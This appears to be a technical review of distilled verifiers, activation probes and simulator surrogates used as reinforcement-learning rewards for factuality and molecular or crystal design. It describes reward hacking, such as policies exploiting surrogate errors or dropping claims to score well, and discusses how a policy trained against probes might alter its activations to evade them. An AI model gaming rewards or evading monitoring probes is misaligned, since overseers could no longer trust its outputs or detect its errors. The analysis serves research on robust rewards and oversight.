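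A student model that still searches for evidence can misread what it finds. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated search failures from reading failures in a fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model. They first made searching easy by giving the system small collections of known evidence. It retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. But it answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that were supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 it gave a definite verdict that the software's validation rules overturned.

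One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model read a sentence stating that the holiday honors those contributions and reasoned that the claim was false, but it gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information". A teacher like this would train the student to treat claims as unverifiable even when there is clear evidence about them.

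Search was still a large source of error in harder conditions. When Pavlíček and colleagues switched to the full Wikipedia and web collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points.

### Swapping the evidence

A developer can test whether a student uses its documents by changing them and counting how many verdicts change. Suppose the pool states that Teixeira became a citizen in November 2020, and the student marks the claim that this happened in 2023 as unsupported. Replacing the date in the pool with November 25th, 2023 should change the verdict to supported. If it doesn't, the student isn't using that sentence. If the student marks a claim as supported, deleting every passage that backs it should change the verdict to unsupported.

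Deleting the evidence doesn't test whether a two-label student reads it when the student already marks the claim unsupported, because that label is still correct without the evidence. A test of VeriFastScore would therefore need both kinds of change, but Rajendhran and colleagues report neither.

Deng and colleagues turn the deletion test into a score:

sensitivity = 100 × (1 − a₁/a₀)

Here a₀ is the model's accuracy with the full document, and a₁ is its accuracy without the sentences it cited. A model that depends entirely on those sentences scores 100. On the FEVER benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 55 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 75, both without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Llama model described earlier scored 11, but 99 when its training included examples with the evidence removed. A low score can also mean that the model cited the wrong sentence.

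Swapping evidence can expose a problem that deleting it misses. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o make accurate evidence false by replacing key names and other details or by reversing the meaning. When Llama3-8B read the false versions, it changed 70% of the verdicts it had consistently got right without documents. When it read accurate evidence, it corrected only 31% of its consistent errors. Sun and colleagues treat the first result as a failure because they want a verifier to resist misleading documents. For a student meant to judge claims by the documents, following the altered text is correct, and the 31% correction rate is the worrying result. GPT-4o's rewrites may contradict the claims more bluntly than real evidence does, which could explain part of the gap. Still, a single rate of changed verdicts would average the two results, so developers should report the rate separately for claims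 that the student gets wrong without documents. Those are the cases where the search has to make a difference.

Training a student to depend on its evidence can lower its measured accuracy. Deng and colleagues found almost no drop on FEVER. On Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims they kept out of training, the ordinarily fine-tuned model was right 84% of the time and the evidence-dependent model 75%. The ordinarily fine-tuned model's sensitivity there was only 4, so it was probably judging many of the claims from memory. A developer who compared the two students on accuracy alone would choose the one that barely used the documents.

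## Distilled models that judge without looking anything up

A student that barely uses its documents is close to being a *closed-book model*, which receives no documents and judges a claim or an answer from its weights alone. Li and colleagues, using KLCF, and Prasad and colleagues, using probes, have trained policies with closed-book rewards, and both policies made fewer false claims afterwards. But missing information limits what a closed-book reward can teach, and better training doesn't remove that limit.

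### The information limit

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines its task as estimating the probability that a claim is true from its text alone. Its example is the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which almost any language model can confirm. The paper suggests using such fact-checkers as reward models.

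Glover Teixeira's citizenship date is harder to judge without looking it up. If the model's weights don't contain the date, "November 2020" and "November 25th, 2023" look about equally plausible, and the model has to give them similar scores. It can at best learn how often claims of that kind are true. If 60% of the policy's citizenship dates for lesser-known athletes are right, the best score for each one is 0.6, and accuracy on the group can't exceed 60%. More labels help only if they contain the missing facts.

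A score of 0.6 can still be useful in reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is the average score of an answer's claims, and nine other claims score 0.95 each. Adding the date lowers the average from 0.95 to 0.915, so training favors leaving it out. That is reasonable if the policy often gets such dates wrong. But the reward is the same whether the policy writes 2020 or 2023, so the policy can't learn the right date from it.

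The outcome is worse if the model has learned the wrong date. It might give the false date 0.8 and the true one 0.3, so the answer would average 0.935 with the false date and 0.885 with the true one. The policy would still score highest by omitting the date, but if another part of the reward favors detail, it would do better to state the false date than the true one.

### How KLCF builds its reward

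Li and colleagues start from the idea that reinforcement learning mainly brings out knowledge a model already has. They reward the policy for stating what its base model knows and for avoiding claims beyond that.

The method tests what the base model knows by having it write eight answers to each of about 13,000 questions, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The base model is a version of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. A second model splits the answers into claims. Software retrieves ten passages for each claim from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and Qwen2.5-72B labels the claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information.

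Li and colleagues use the labels in two ways. First, they make a checklist of supported claims for each question, leaving out duplicates and unimportant items. With the 14-billion-parameter model, this reduces an average of 38 supported claims per question to 11. Second, they fine-tune a copy of the base model to predict whether a claim is supported or refuted. They call this closed-book student the truthfulness reward model.

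During training, another model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. If C, X and M are the numbers of consistent, contradicted and missing items, the checklist gives two rewards:

R_recall = C/(C + X + M)

R_precision = C/(C + X)

The second is 0 if the answer covers no items at all. The truthfulness model gives each of the answer's T claims a score s between 0 and 1, and the third reward is their average:

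R_truth = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T

The full reward is

R = κ·R_recall + γ·R_precision + μ·R_truth + 0.1·R_general + R_length + R_format

The weights κ, γ and μ add up to 1, and the best values in the experiments were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If an answer agrees with six items on an 11-item checklist, contradicts one and misses four, R_recall is 0.55 and R_precision is 0.86. With those weights and an average truthfulness score of 0.9, the three weighted factual terms add up to 0.80. R_general comes from a small model of human preferences and keeps answers readable, and the last two terms penalize answers that are too long or badly formatted.

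Every item on the checklist came from the base model and is supported by Wikipedia, so the checklist isn't purely closed-book. If even one of the base model's eight answers gave Teixeira's correct citizenship date, that date can go on the checklist, and a policy that writes 2023 loses reward for contradicting it. If all eight answers gave 2023, the checklist has no correct date to contradict. The checklist can therefore catch errors the base model makes only some of the time, but it will usually miss errors the base model makes consistently, and for those the reward depends on the truthfulness model.

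That closed-book model may judge the training questions better than new ones, because its labels come from the same questions that the policy trains on. If Wikipedia refuted the 2023 date, the model may have trained on that verdict several times and memorized it. Memorized verdicts wouldn't help with new questions, which is a reason to doubt that developers can reuse the model indefinitely.

### What the labels taught the truthfulness model

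Li and colleagues tested each size of truthfulness model on 3,000 claims, half supported and half refuted. They compared each one with the same base model given a few worked examples in its prompt. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1 scores, with supported claims as the positive class, as in the paper's description of the data.

| Parameters | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Refuted claims caught, prompted | Refuted claims caught, fine-tuned |
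|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 78.1% | 81.9% | 81% | 77% |
| 14 billion | 81.0% | 83.5% | 80% | 79% |
| 32 billion | 82.0% | 83.3% | 81% | 78% |

Fine-tuning added only 3.7, 2.5 and 1.3 points of accuracy. These small gains suggest that most of the student's ability was already in the base model, and that the labels mainly trained it to use that ability. This is consistent with the information limit, because labels can train a model to use facts it already contains but can't supply facts for claims outside the training data.

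At all three sizes, the fine-tuned models improved by approving more of the supported claims, but they caught slightly fewer of the refuted ones, perhaps partly because the training data contained two supported claims for every refuted one, which would push a model towards approval. The fine-tuned models are probably still better overall, since a stricter cutoff would recover some of the missed errors and the reward uses the raw score anyway. But these results give developers little evidence that paying for the labels would help them catch more errors.

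Claims that couldn't be settled from Wikipedia are a bigger problem. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B labeled about 693,000 claims, of which 80% were supported, 4% refuted and 17% unsettled. On questions written from Wikipedia articles, nearly a third of claims were unsettled. Li and colleagues dropped the unsettled claims from the training data. The policy can still make such claims during training, and the truthfulness model then has to score them without having seen any examples.

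The final evaluation, by contrast, counts a claim as an error if the evidence doesn't support it. That may help explain why the average truthfulness reward reached about 0.95 during the 14-billion-parameter run, although the finished policy's precision was only 0.55 on LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics. The comparison is rough, because the training questions were different and many were easier. Still, a developer watching only the reward would have thought the policy had almost stopped making mistakes.

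### What the policy learned

Li and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter policy with different parts of the reward. In the table, FActScore is the percentage of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supports. LongWiki recall is the number of supported claims in an answer divided by 32, capped at 1. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to the base model's on LongFact, another set of questions that call for long answers.

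| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | FActScore | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | 46.8% | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 48.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.552 | 0.681 | 61.2% | 94.6% |
| Search-based FActScore | 0.473 | 0.532 | 54.8% | 54.7% |

The truthfulness reward alone raised precision from 0.435 to 0.724 and cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. These averages correspond to roughly 49 claims per answer for the base model, 21 of them supported, and about 16 for the trained policy, 12 of them supported. The policy therefore dropped about 23 unsupported claims and nine supported ones. It improved mostly by leaving claims out, which is what a closed-book score can train a policy to do.

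With the checklist alone, by contrast, the policy covered slightly more facts but lost some precision, because this reward doesn't count claims about anything off the list. Combining the two rewards kept recall at the base model's level and still raised precision by 12 points. KLCF's balance of recall and precision therefore depends on the checklist, and developers have to use search to build one for every training question.

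The combined reward also beat a live search-based reward on search-based tests, which is surprising for a distilled model. This may be because the truthfulness model gives each claim a graded score, so the policy can learn from small differences that are lost in a yes-or-no verdict. The search-based reward also had no checklist to encourage detail. But when Li and colleagues started from a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, the search-based reward gave a higher FActScore (57.6% against 55.7%) and higher LongWiki precision (0.647 against 0.597), though KLCF kept much better recall.

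All of these factuality scores depend on the model that produced the labels. Qwen2.5-72B labeled the training claims and also judged the claims in the final tests. For FActScore, it used the same copy of Wikipedia both times. If it tends to approve claims that only partly match a passage, the student will learn to approve them, the policy will learn to write them, and the tests will count them as correct. GPT-4.1, a different model, also compared the responses, but its preferences reward thoroughness as well as accuracy, and the comparison was against a base model with no instruction training, which is easy to beat. Human checks on a few hundred claims, or a second verifier from another model family, would show how much of the gain is real.

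Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and that using it as a stand-in for the truth could reinforce its mistakes. They expect the Wikipedia labels to correct some of those mistakes. They also accept that the policy can't learn new facts this way, and say they chose this deliberately so that it would express honestly what it has already learned. This may be enough for developers who want a policy to stop inventing things, but it is less suitable for those who adopted a tool verifier to find errors in what the policy has learned.

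### Probes that read a frozen model

KLCF's student writes its verdict as text. Prasad and colleagues instead read the verdict from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They hoped the activations might represent doubt about a claim even when the model states the claim confidently.

They began with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, and about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, found 65% of the claims in Gemma's answers supported and 23% unsupported. The rest went into a third group because the evidence was insufficient or Gemini's two checks disagreed. Gemma then had to keep, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions.

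These grades show the information limit. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim. A model has to know the answer to correct a claim, but it can retract one just by recognizing that it doesn't know.

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels, using activations from a frozen copy of Gemma:

- The localization probe finds the stretches of text that contain a checkable claim.
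- The classification probe estimates whether the claim is false.
- The correction probe estimates whether a correction fixed the error.
- The retraction probe estimates whether a retraction withdrew the right claim.

During training, the policy writes an answer and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false. The policy then writes 32 responses to each flagged claim in a separate context. The frozen model reads each response, and the correction or retraction probe turns the model's activations into a reward. The frozen model also serves as an ordinary judge, rejecting unreadable or vague responses. Retractions are easier to get right, so their reward is capped at 0.65, and an adjustable penalty pushes the policy towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

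The reward applies only to these responses, not to the original answer. Any gain in the policy's accuracy when it writes normally is a side effect of learning to deal with its errors.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system makes 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. The system includes the probes as well as the policy. While the policy writes, the probes watch for likely errors, and when they flag one, the policy writes 32 responses. Software picks one with the probes' help and inserts it into the answer, and the policy continues from there. The 58 points have three sources:

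| Source of the reduction | Points |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| After reading an inserted correction or retraction, the policy makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve errors already in the answer | 13 |

Only the first 10 points remain if a developer deploys the policy without the probes. The average number of false claims per answer then falls from 17.5 to 15.8, out of about 63. The largest part, 35 points, requires running the probes while the policy writes. Much of that part doesn't require reinforcement learning. The original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims with the same probes and its own untrained responses inserted. Training the policy and choosing among 32 responses account for the other 27 points.

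The probes missed many errors. In validation, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. *AUC* is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In use, the probe has to classify claims found by the localization probe, using the trained policy's own activations. With responses kept out of the answer, 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 61% of the false claims. With responses inserted, the figures were 85% and 56%.

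Training puts no direct pressure on errors that the probes miss, because the policy never has to respond to them. The paper's detailed results are consistent with this. Without inserted responses, the false claims that the probes caught fell by 12% over 360 training steps, from 10.9 to 9.6 per answer, while those they missed fell by 6.5%, from 6.6 to 6.2. The difference is modest, and the missed errors did fall, so the policy didn't just replace errors that the probes catch with errors that they miss. But the probes still missed about six false claims per answer at the end of training.

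The trained policy also gives up correct claims that the probe flags by mistake. Before training, Gemma stood by 37% of these claims, but afterwards it stood by almost none, because the reward gives no credit for keeping a claim. The probe raised about 1.3 false alarms per answer without inserted responses and 0.9 with them, and the 58% figure already counts the resulting changes as errors. If lawyers or doctors will rely on the answers, the reward may also need to give the policy credit for defending true statements.

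Inserted responses can also disrupt an answer. When Prasad and colleagues asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the policy correctly withdrew a detail it had made up. Later in the same answer, it wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong this way.

Gemini supplied the labels and also graded the final answers using the same prompts, so these results, like KLCF's, depend on the grader that supplied the labels. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, which offers some protection against errors that Gemini makes consistently.

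### Reading activations or asking the model

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with asking the frozen Gemma to grade responses itself, which could work if Gemma already contains the information. The original Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged error. Either the probes or Gemma then picked the best one, with Gemma giving each a mark from 1 to 10. The probes' choice resolved the error 34% of the time and Gemma's 22%, compared with 17% for a response chosen at random. In an earlier version of the project, they had trained a policy on Gemma's marks, and it made more false claims than before.

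Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found another case in which a model's activations contained more information than its answers. They trained a small model on logic puzzles and rewarded it for asserting that a conclusion followed, even without a valid proof. In some runs the model came to assert this almost every time, yet a simple probe fitted before training could still read the right answer from its activations. But a logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so this doesn't show that a probe can find a fact that was never in the weights.

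The comparison with Gemma's marks was also uneven, because the two reward probes learned from about 628,000 graded responses while Gemma had only a prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy at judging claims rose from 64.5% when asked directly to 81.0% with a few examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning added only another 2.5 points. So some of the probes' advantage over Gemma may come from a poor prompt. A judge fine-tuned on the same labels would be a fairer comparison, though it would take more compute to run than a probe.

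### Whether the policy can evade the probe

A policy trained against a probe may continue the behavior but learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found this when it kept the probes fixed during training.

Prasad and colleagues reply that their reward probes read the frozen copy of Gemma. The policy can change its own activations without affecting the reward, because only its text reaches the frozen model. The other checks require that text to be natural and specific. They conclude that, in their experiment, learning to deal with errors was easier for the policy than evading the probe. They add that more training could change this, and that further work is needed to find out how well the protection holds.

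They also tested whether the reward probes still work on the trained policy's activations. The probes chose among 32 responses using activations from either the frozen model or the policy, and the chosen response resolved the error about 55% of the time in both cases. A developer can therefore run the probes on the deployed policy without keeping a second model in memory. The result is weaker evidence about evasion, because there was little reason to expect the probes to fail on the policy's activations when training never rewarded the policy for changing them. The policy could still find wording that the frozen model mistakes for a good correction, and grading high-scoring responses with a search can help detect this.

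### Confidence scores as a cheaper alternative

A language model gives every word it writes a probability, and a developer can use the average as a confidence score without collecting any labels. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared this score with probes on 500 trivia questions and seven models. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the confidence score detected wrong answers better than the probes did. Its AUC was 0.761 against 0.660 for the probes on Pythia-6.9B, and 0.752 against 0.671 on Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three models, the gap was 0.02 to 0.04.

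By contrast, Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets with three models and found that methods based on internal representations often beat those based on output probabilities. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the studies set different tasks. Roy and colleagues' models wrote short answers, where a low probability is a fairly direct sign that the model is guessing. Vazhentsev and colleagues judged standalone claims, some written by people, so a low probability might only mean that the wording was unusual. Roy and colleagues also trained simple linear probes on about 400 questions at a time, while Prasad and colleagues' probes had far more labels than those in either study.

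Flawed benchmarks can inflate a detection method's score. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods and found that four of six popular datasets put the correct answer and the false one in the same prompt. On one of these four, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUC of 0.98 without using a model. The other two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, have no such leak. On HaluBench, probes trained on labels reached 0.91, while methods that used no labels were close to guessing. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A high AUC on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work as a reward, and developers should test it on their own policy's claims.

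Confidence can also serve directly as a reward. Intuitor, an existing method that Li and colleagues used as a baseline, rewards the policy for being confident and uses no labels. Starting from the fine-tuned model, it raised LongWiki precision from 0.532 to 0.580, compared with 0.597 for KLCF. KLCF did much better on recall (0.663 against 0.505), but its labels added little precision. It makes sense to try a confidence score before collecting hundreds of thousands of labels.

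Confidence scores come from the policy itself, which gives its stable errors a high probability, so those errors will tend to score well. A trained probe might do better, because it can learn from its labels that exact dates for obscure people are often wrong, however sure the model seems. The probe also doesn't have to be on a model from the policy's family. *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that a probe on one model can detect unsupported statements written by another. However, none of these comparisons reports slips and stable errors separately, and a detector could reach a respectable AUC by catching only the slips.

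## Distilled models that stand in for a simulator

A model trained to replace a physical simulator is called a *surrogate*. Its input contains nearly everything it needs, because the simulator computes its answer from the design itself. A closed-book model, by contrast, can't judge Glover Teixeira's citizenship date unless its weights contain the date. Docking software, for example, is a simulator that estimates how well a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein. For a given protein, the molecule's structure largely determines the score, much as a program's text determines which tests it passes, so more labels can keep improving the surrogate. *Understanding active learning of molecular docking and its applications* (2024) points out that docking surrogates often take only the molecule as input. They learn about the protein indirectly from the labels, so a new protein requires new labels.

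A simulator is also a more convenient teacher than a search engine, because it gives a number for almost any input, while searches often leave a claim unsettled. However, *CrystalGym* (2025), which uses quantum-mechanical calculations directly as a reward, expects them to fail on physically impossible crystals. Developers can also choose what to simulate, such as a type of molecule the surrogate is unsure about. Because no language model reads the evidence, the teacher can't share a false belief that the policy picked up from similar training text.

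A surrogate can still lose its independence from the policy trained on its scores. At first, the surrogate's errors have little to do with the policy's. But training moves the policy towards designs that the surrogate overrates, so the surrogate's errors become concentrated on what the policy produces.

### Choosing which molecules to simulate

In molecular design, the policy is a generator that proposes molecules. Dodds, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Sample efficient reinforcement learning with active learning for molecular design*, used REINVENT, a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text. Their loop trains the generator and the surrogate together:

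1. The generator writes a batch of molecules.
2. The surrogate predicts each molecule's docking score.
3. An acquisition rule picks some of the molecules, and docking software scores them.
4. The surrogate retrains on the 1,000 most recent docking results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the batch has used up its share of docking runs.
6. The generator updates on rewards that combine the docking score with cheap measures such as molecular weight and drug-likeness. Molecules that weren't docked either use the predicted score or don't count.

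The first picks are random, because the surrogate has no data yet. Choosing new training examples in this way is called *active learning*.

Let μ(x) be the surrogate's predicted score for molecule x and σ(x) its uncertainty about that score. The common acquisition rules pick the molecules with the highest values of a(x):

Highest predicted score (greedy): a(x) = μ(x)

Highest uncertainty: a(x) = σ(x)

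Upper confidence bound: a(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x)

The constant β sets how much uncertainty counts, and Dodds and colleagues set it to 1. Their surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 200 decision trees, and σ is the standard deviation of those predictions. Developers using neural networks can train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ.

The rules can pick different molecules, as in this invented example. Real docking scores are negative, and lower values mean a better fit, so the signs here are reversed.

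| Molecule | Predicted score, μ | Uncertainty, σ | μ + σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 10.6 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| C | 8.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

The greedy rule picks A, the uncertainty rule picks C, and the upper confidence bound picks B. The surrogate would learn the most from simulating C and little from simulating A, but C is probably a poor molecule. B might be better than A, and the surrogate will learn something from simulating it either way. Dodds and colleagues compared the upper confidence bound with the greedy rule on a shape-matching program that takes less compute, and found 147 good molecules with the upper confidence bound and 116 with the greedy rule.

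### Using the surrogate as a filter

For their docking experiment, Dodds and colleagues chose the protein RXRα and counted a molecule as a hit if it docked better than a known binder. Each method could use up to 30,000 docking runs.

| Method | Hits | Hits per 1,000 docking runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no surrogate | 37 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, first version with a surrogate | 48 | 1.6 |
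| Active learning on a fixed library of 100,000 molecules | about 356 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning, tuned version with a surrogate | 2,459 | 82 |
| Same, but picking molecules by predicted total reward | about 203 | 7 |

The tuned version found 66 times as many hits as reinforcement learning alone, but that is a weak baseline. The fixed library was a random sample from the untrained generator, and it contained 3.7 hits per 1,000 molecules, three times the rate of reinforcement learning. The other parts of the reward may explain reinforcement learning's low rate, since features that improve docking can make a molecule less drug-like. The gain over active learning on the library is about sevenfold, although the library had only 369 hits to find.

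The first version used the surrogate's predictions as rewards for the molecules that weren't docked. The tuned version docked 64 of every 512 molecules and updated the generator only on those, so the surrogate acted only as a filter. In the shape-matching experiments, dropping the predicted rewards alone raised the number of hits from 48 to 147, even though the predictions were off by only 0.046 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

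Errors in the predicted rewards are one likely reason. When Dodds and colleagues added random noise to the true scores, the generator also found fewer hits. But dropping the predictions meant that the generator learned only from the most promising molecules, and they think this selection explains much of the gain. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

A filter also handles the surrogate's errors better than a reward does. If the surrogate overrates a molecule, the acquisition rule is likely to pick it, and docking corrects the score before the generator learns from it. If the surrogate underrates a molecule, nobody may ever dock it, so a filter can still miss good designs. Developers could try the same approach with a search-based verifier, using a student to select which answers to check and training only on the verifier's verdicts. The false claims that the student rated highest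 would then be among the most likely to be checked.

The last row of the table shows a drawback of filtering on the docking score alone. The generator improved that score quickly, but its molecules became less drug-like, so many of the 2,459 hits had a poor total reward. Picking molecules by predicted total reward cut the number of hits to about 203, but all of them scored at least 0.85 out of 1 overall.

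Newer methods need fewer simulations. Kopf, Nevado and Schwaller (2026), in *Sample Efficient Generative Optimization for Molecular Design*, use the surrogate to steer the generator towards promising molecules, then simulate the best candidate and use the result to update both the surrogate and the generator. On a docking task, they found ten hits with roughly half as many simulations as existing methods needed.

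### When the surrogate has to supply the reward

Some simulations are too slow for a filter to be enough. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Metni et al., 2022) trained a policy to reduce the drag on an aircraft wing by adjusting how much air its surface blows out or sucks in. Each airflow simulation takes two to three minutes, and training needed about 9 million rewards, so running the simulations one after another would have taken at least 34 years. Eberhard and colleagues instead ran about 3,000 simulations and used a neural network to supply the rewards, retraining it every 10,000 episodes on new simulations of designs the policy had tried.

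A policy trained on a network that was never retrained on new data barely improved on the starting design. With retraining, drag fell sharply after the early updates, probably because each update removed errors that the policy had been exploiting.

Drug designers need similar amounts of compute when they replace docking with more accurate simulations of how tightly a molecule binds. In *Generative Active Learning for Molecular Design with REINVENT*, Klähn, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used about 46,000 GPU-hours to simulate 5,500 molecules, or roughly eight GPU-hours each. In each round, they trained REINVENT on a surrogate's predictions, grouped the generated molecules by structure, and simulated 100 of the highest-scoring ones from across the groups. They then used the results to update the surrogate for the next round. The surrogate's errors go uncorrected between updates, so REINVENT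 can learn to generate molecules that the surrogate overrates.

### Why average test error misleads

Developers usually test a surrogate on held-out examples from the same source as its training data. A low average error on those examples is weak evidence that the surrogate will be accurate on the designs an optimizer picks.

One is selection. Suppose each prediction is the true score plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. If τ is the standard deviation of the true scores and s that of the errors, the average error among designs with predicted score p is

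s²/(τ² + s²) × (p − m)

where m is the average score. With τ = 1 and s = 0.5, the errors average zero across all designs. But among the top 1 in 1,000 by predicted score, the surrogate overrates designs by 0.75 on average, because designs with lucky errors are more likely to reach the top. A surrogate can correct for this by pulling extreme predictions towards the average, and ordinary training encourages it to do so. However, the correction is only right for designs that resemble the training data.

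The other reason is that the optimizer moves away from the training data. In Eberhard and colleagues' molecular experiments, the initial training set contained about 134,000 molecules with at most nine atoms, not counting hydrogen. In one task, the policy could make 40 changes and built much larger molecules. A policy trained with a surrogate that never received new data learned to find molecules that the surrogate wrongly rated as drug-like. A policy trained with a surrogate that received 400 new labels every 500 episodes did about as well as one trained on the true score. In another task, the policy could make only five changes to an existing molecule, so it stayed close to the training set. There, the two surrogates worked equally well, and their predictions agreed closely with simulations of molecules sampled during training. Testing on held-out molecules from the original set would have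 revealed little of the difference between the surrogates in the first task, because those molecules were all small.

Loeffler, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Molecular Design*, saw a similar failure in an earlier version of the system that Klähn and colleagues used. When the surrogate alone constrained REINVENT, it began generating molecules with very long carbon chains because the surrogate scored them highly. Test error was a poor guide to this weakness because it barely changed across the surrogates they built. They added drug-likeness and a filter for unwanted structures to the reward, partly to keep the generator among molecules that the surrogate could judge. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) had already warned that an unrestricted optimizer would exploit property predictors wherever they fail to generalize.

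### What re-simulating the top molecules reveals

A better test is to simulate the designs that the surrogate scores highest after the policy has trained on it. Klähn and colleagues did this in every round, so they could compare the surrogate's ranking of these designs with the simulator's. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table covers five runs on one protein, which differ in how the reward encouraged molecules that chemists could make. The last column gives the typical structural similarity between pairs of the 25 strongest binders, from 0 to 1.

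| Measure of how easy a molecule is to make | Rank correlation among top picks | Similarity of best molecules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27, rising to 0.51 | 0.30 |
| RAScore | below 0.24 | 0.15 |
| M1Score | below 0.14 | 0.20 |
| RAScore and M1Score together | 0.79 to 0.81 after the first round | 0.48 |
| AiZynthFinder | 0.44 to 0.68 after the first round | 0.29 |

The surrogate ranked its top picks most accurately in the run whose best molecules were most alike, and least accurately in the two runs whose best molecules were most varied. This may be because a generator that keeps proposing similar molecules gives the surrogate plenty of relevant training data. If so, a high correlation may reflect a narrower search rather than a generally better surrogate. Five runs are too few to be sure. The top picks also have similar predicted scores, which tends to lower the correlation, but these are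 the molecules for which accurate ranking matters most.

The search sometimes worked even with a poor ranking. The 25 strongest binders in the M1Score run had a median simulated binding energy of −38 kcal/mol, slightly better than the −37 in the run with no such measure. But the search found the strongest of them in the first round, and later rounds brought no improvement.

### Learned potentials for crystals

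In materials science, developers can often use a surrogate that someone else has trained. Researchers usually calculate a crystal's energy with *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method. A *learned interatomic potential* is a neural network trained on many DFT results to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. According to *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026), DFT would be the most reliable reward but is too slow for reinforcement learning, and learned potentials are a reasonable substitute. The paper's reward comes from a potential called UMA, which was also used to prepare the generator's training structures, and the researchers acknowledge that this is partly circular.

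Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, also used UMA. Their generator proposes the elements in a crystal and where the atoms go, and UMA shifts the atoms into a more stable arrangement and calculates the energy. The main part of the reward is

r = −clip(E, 0, 1)

E is the crystal's *energy above the hull*, the amount by which its energy per atom exceeds that of the most stable combination of known materials with the same elements. Clipping sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Other terms reward novelty and variety. Training involved scoring about 48,000 crystals, with up to 100 rounds of adjustment for each.

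Prakash and colleagues added the clip because, when the reward had no upper limit, the policy moved towards a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compounds that UMA predicted to be far below the hull. They attribute this partly to UMA and partly to the small number of known lithium–oxygen compounds in the comparison. The clip removed the extra reward for such predictions. The researchers also gave the lowest reward to any crystal predicted to be more than 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom below the hull, because they considered a value that low to be an error by the potential.

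After training, the share of generated crystals that were new, distinct and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. The benchmark used for this result requires at least two of three learned potentials to predict that a crystal is stable enough, and UMA is one of the three. The potentials may share errors, so Prakash and colleagues also checked some crystals with DFT.

### Rechecking the crystals with quantum mechanics

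They wrote down how they would choose the crystals before running any calculations, then drew most of them at random within categories. They used DFT to adjust each structure again, starting from UMA's version, and to calculate its energy. Two of the 90 calculations failed. Of the rest, 67 involved elements with enough known compounds for a reliable comparison.

| Source of the crystals | Number checked | Average difference, eV per atom | Same side of the 0.1 cutoff |
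|---|---|---|---|
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 4 | 0.005 | 3 |
| Policy from an early version of the reward | 28 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Policy from a later version | 13 | 0.019 | 12 |
| Final policy | 22 | 0.026 | 20 |
| All | 67 | 0.016 | 63 |

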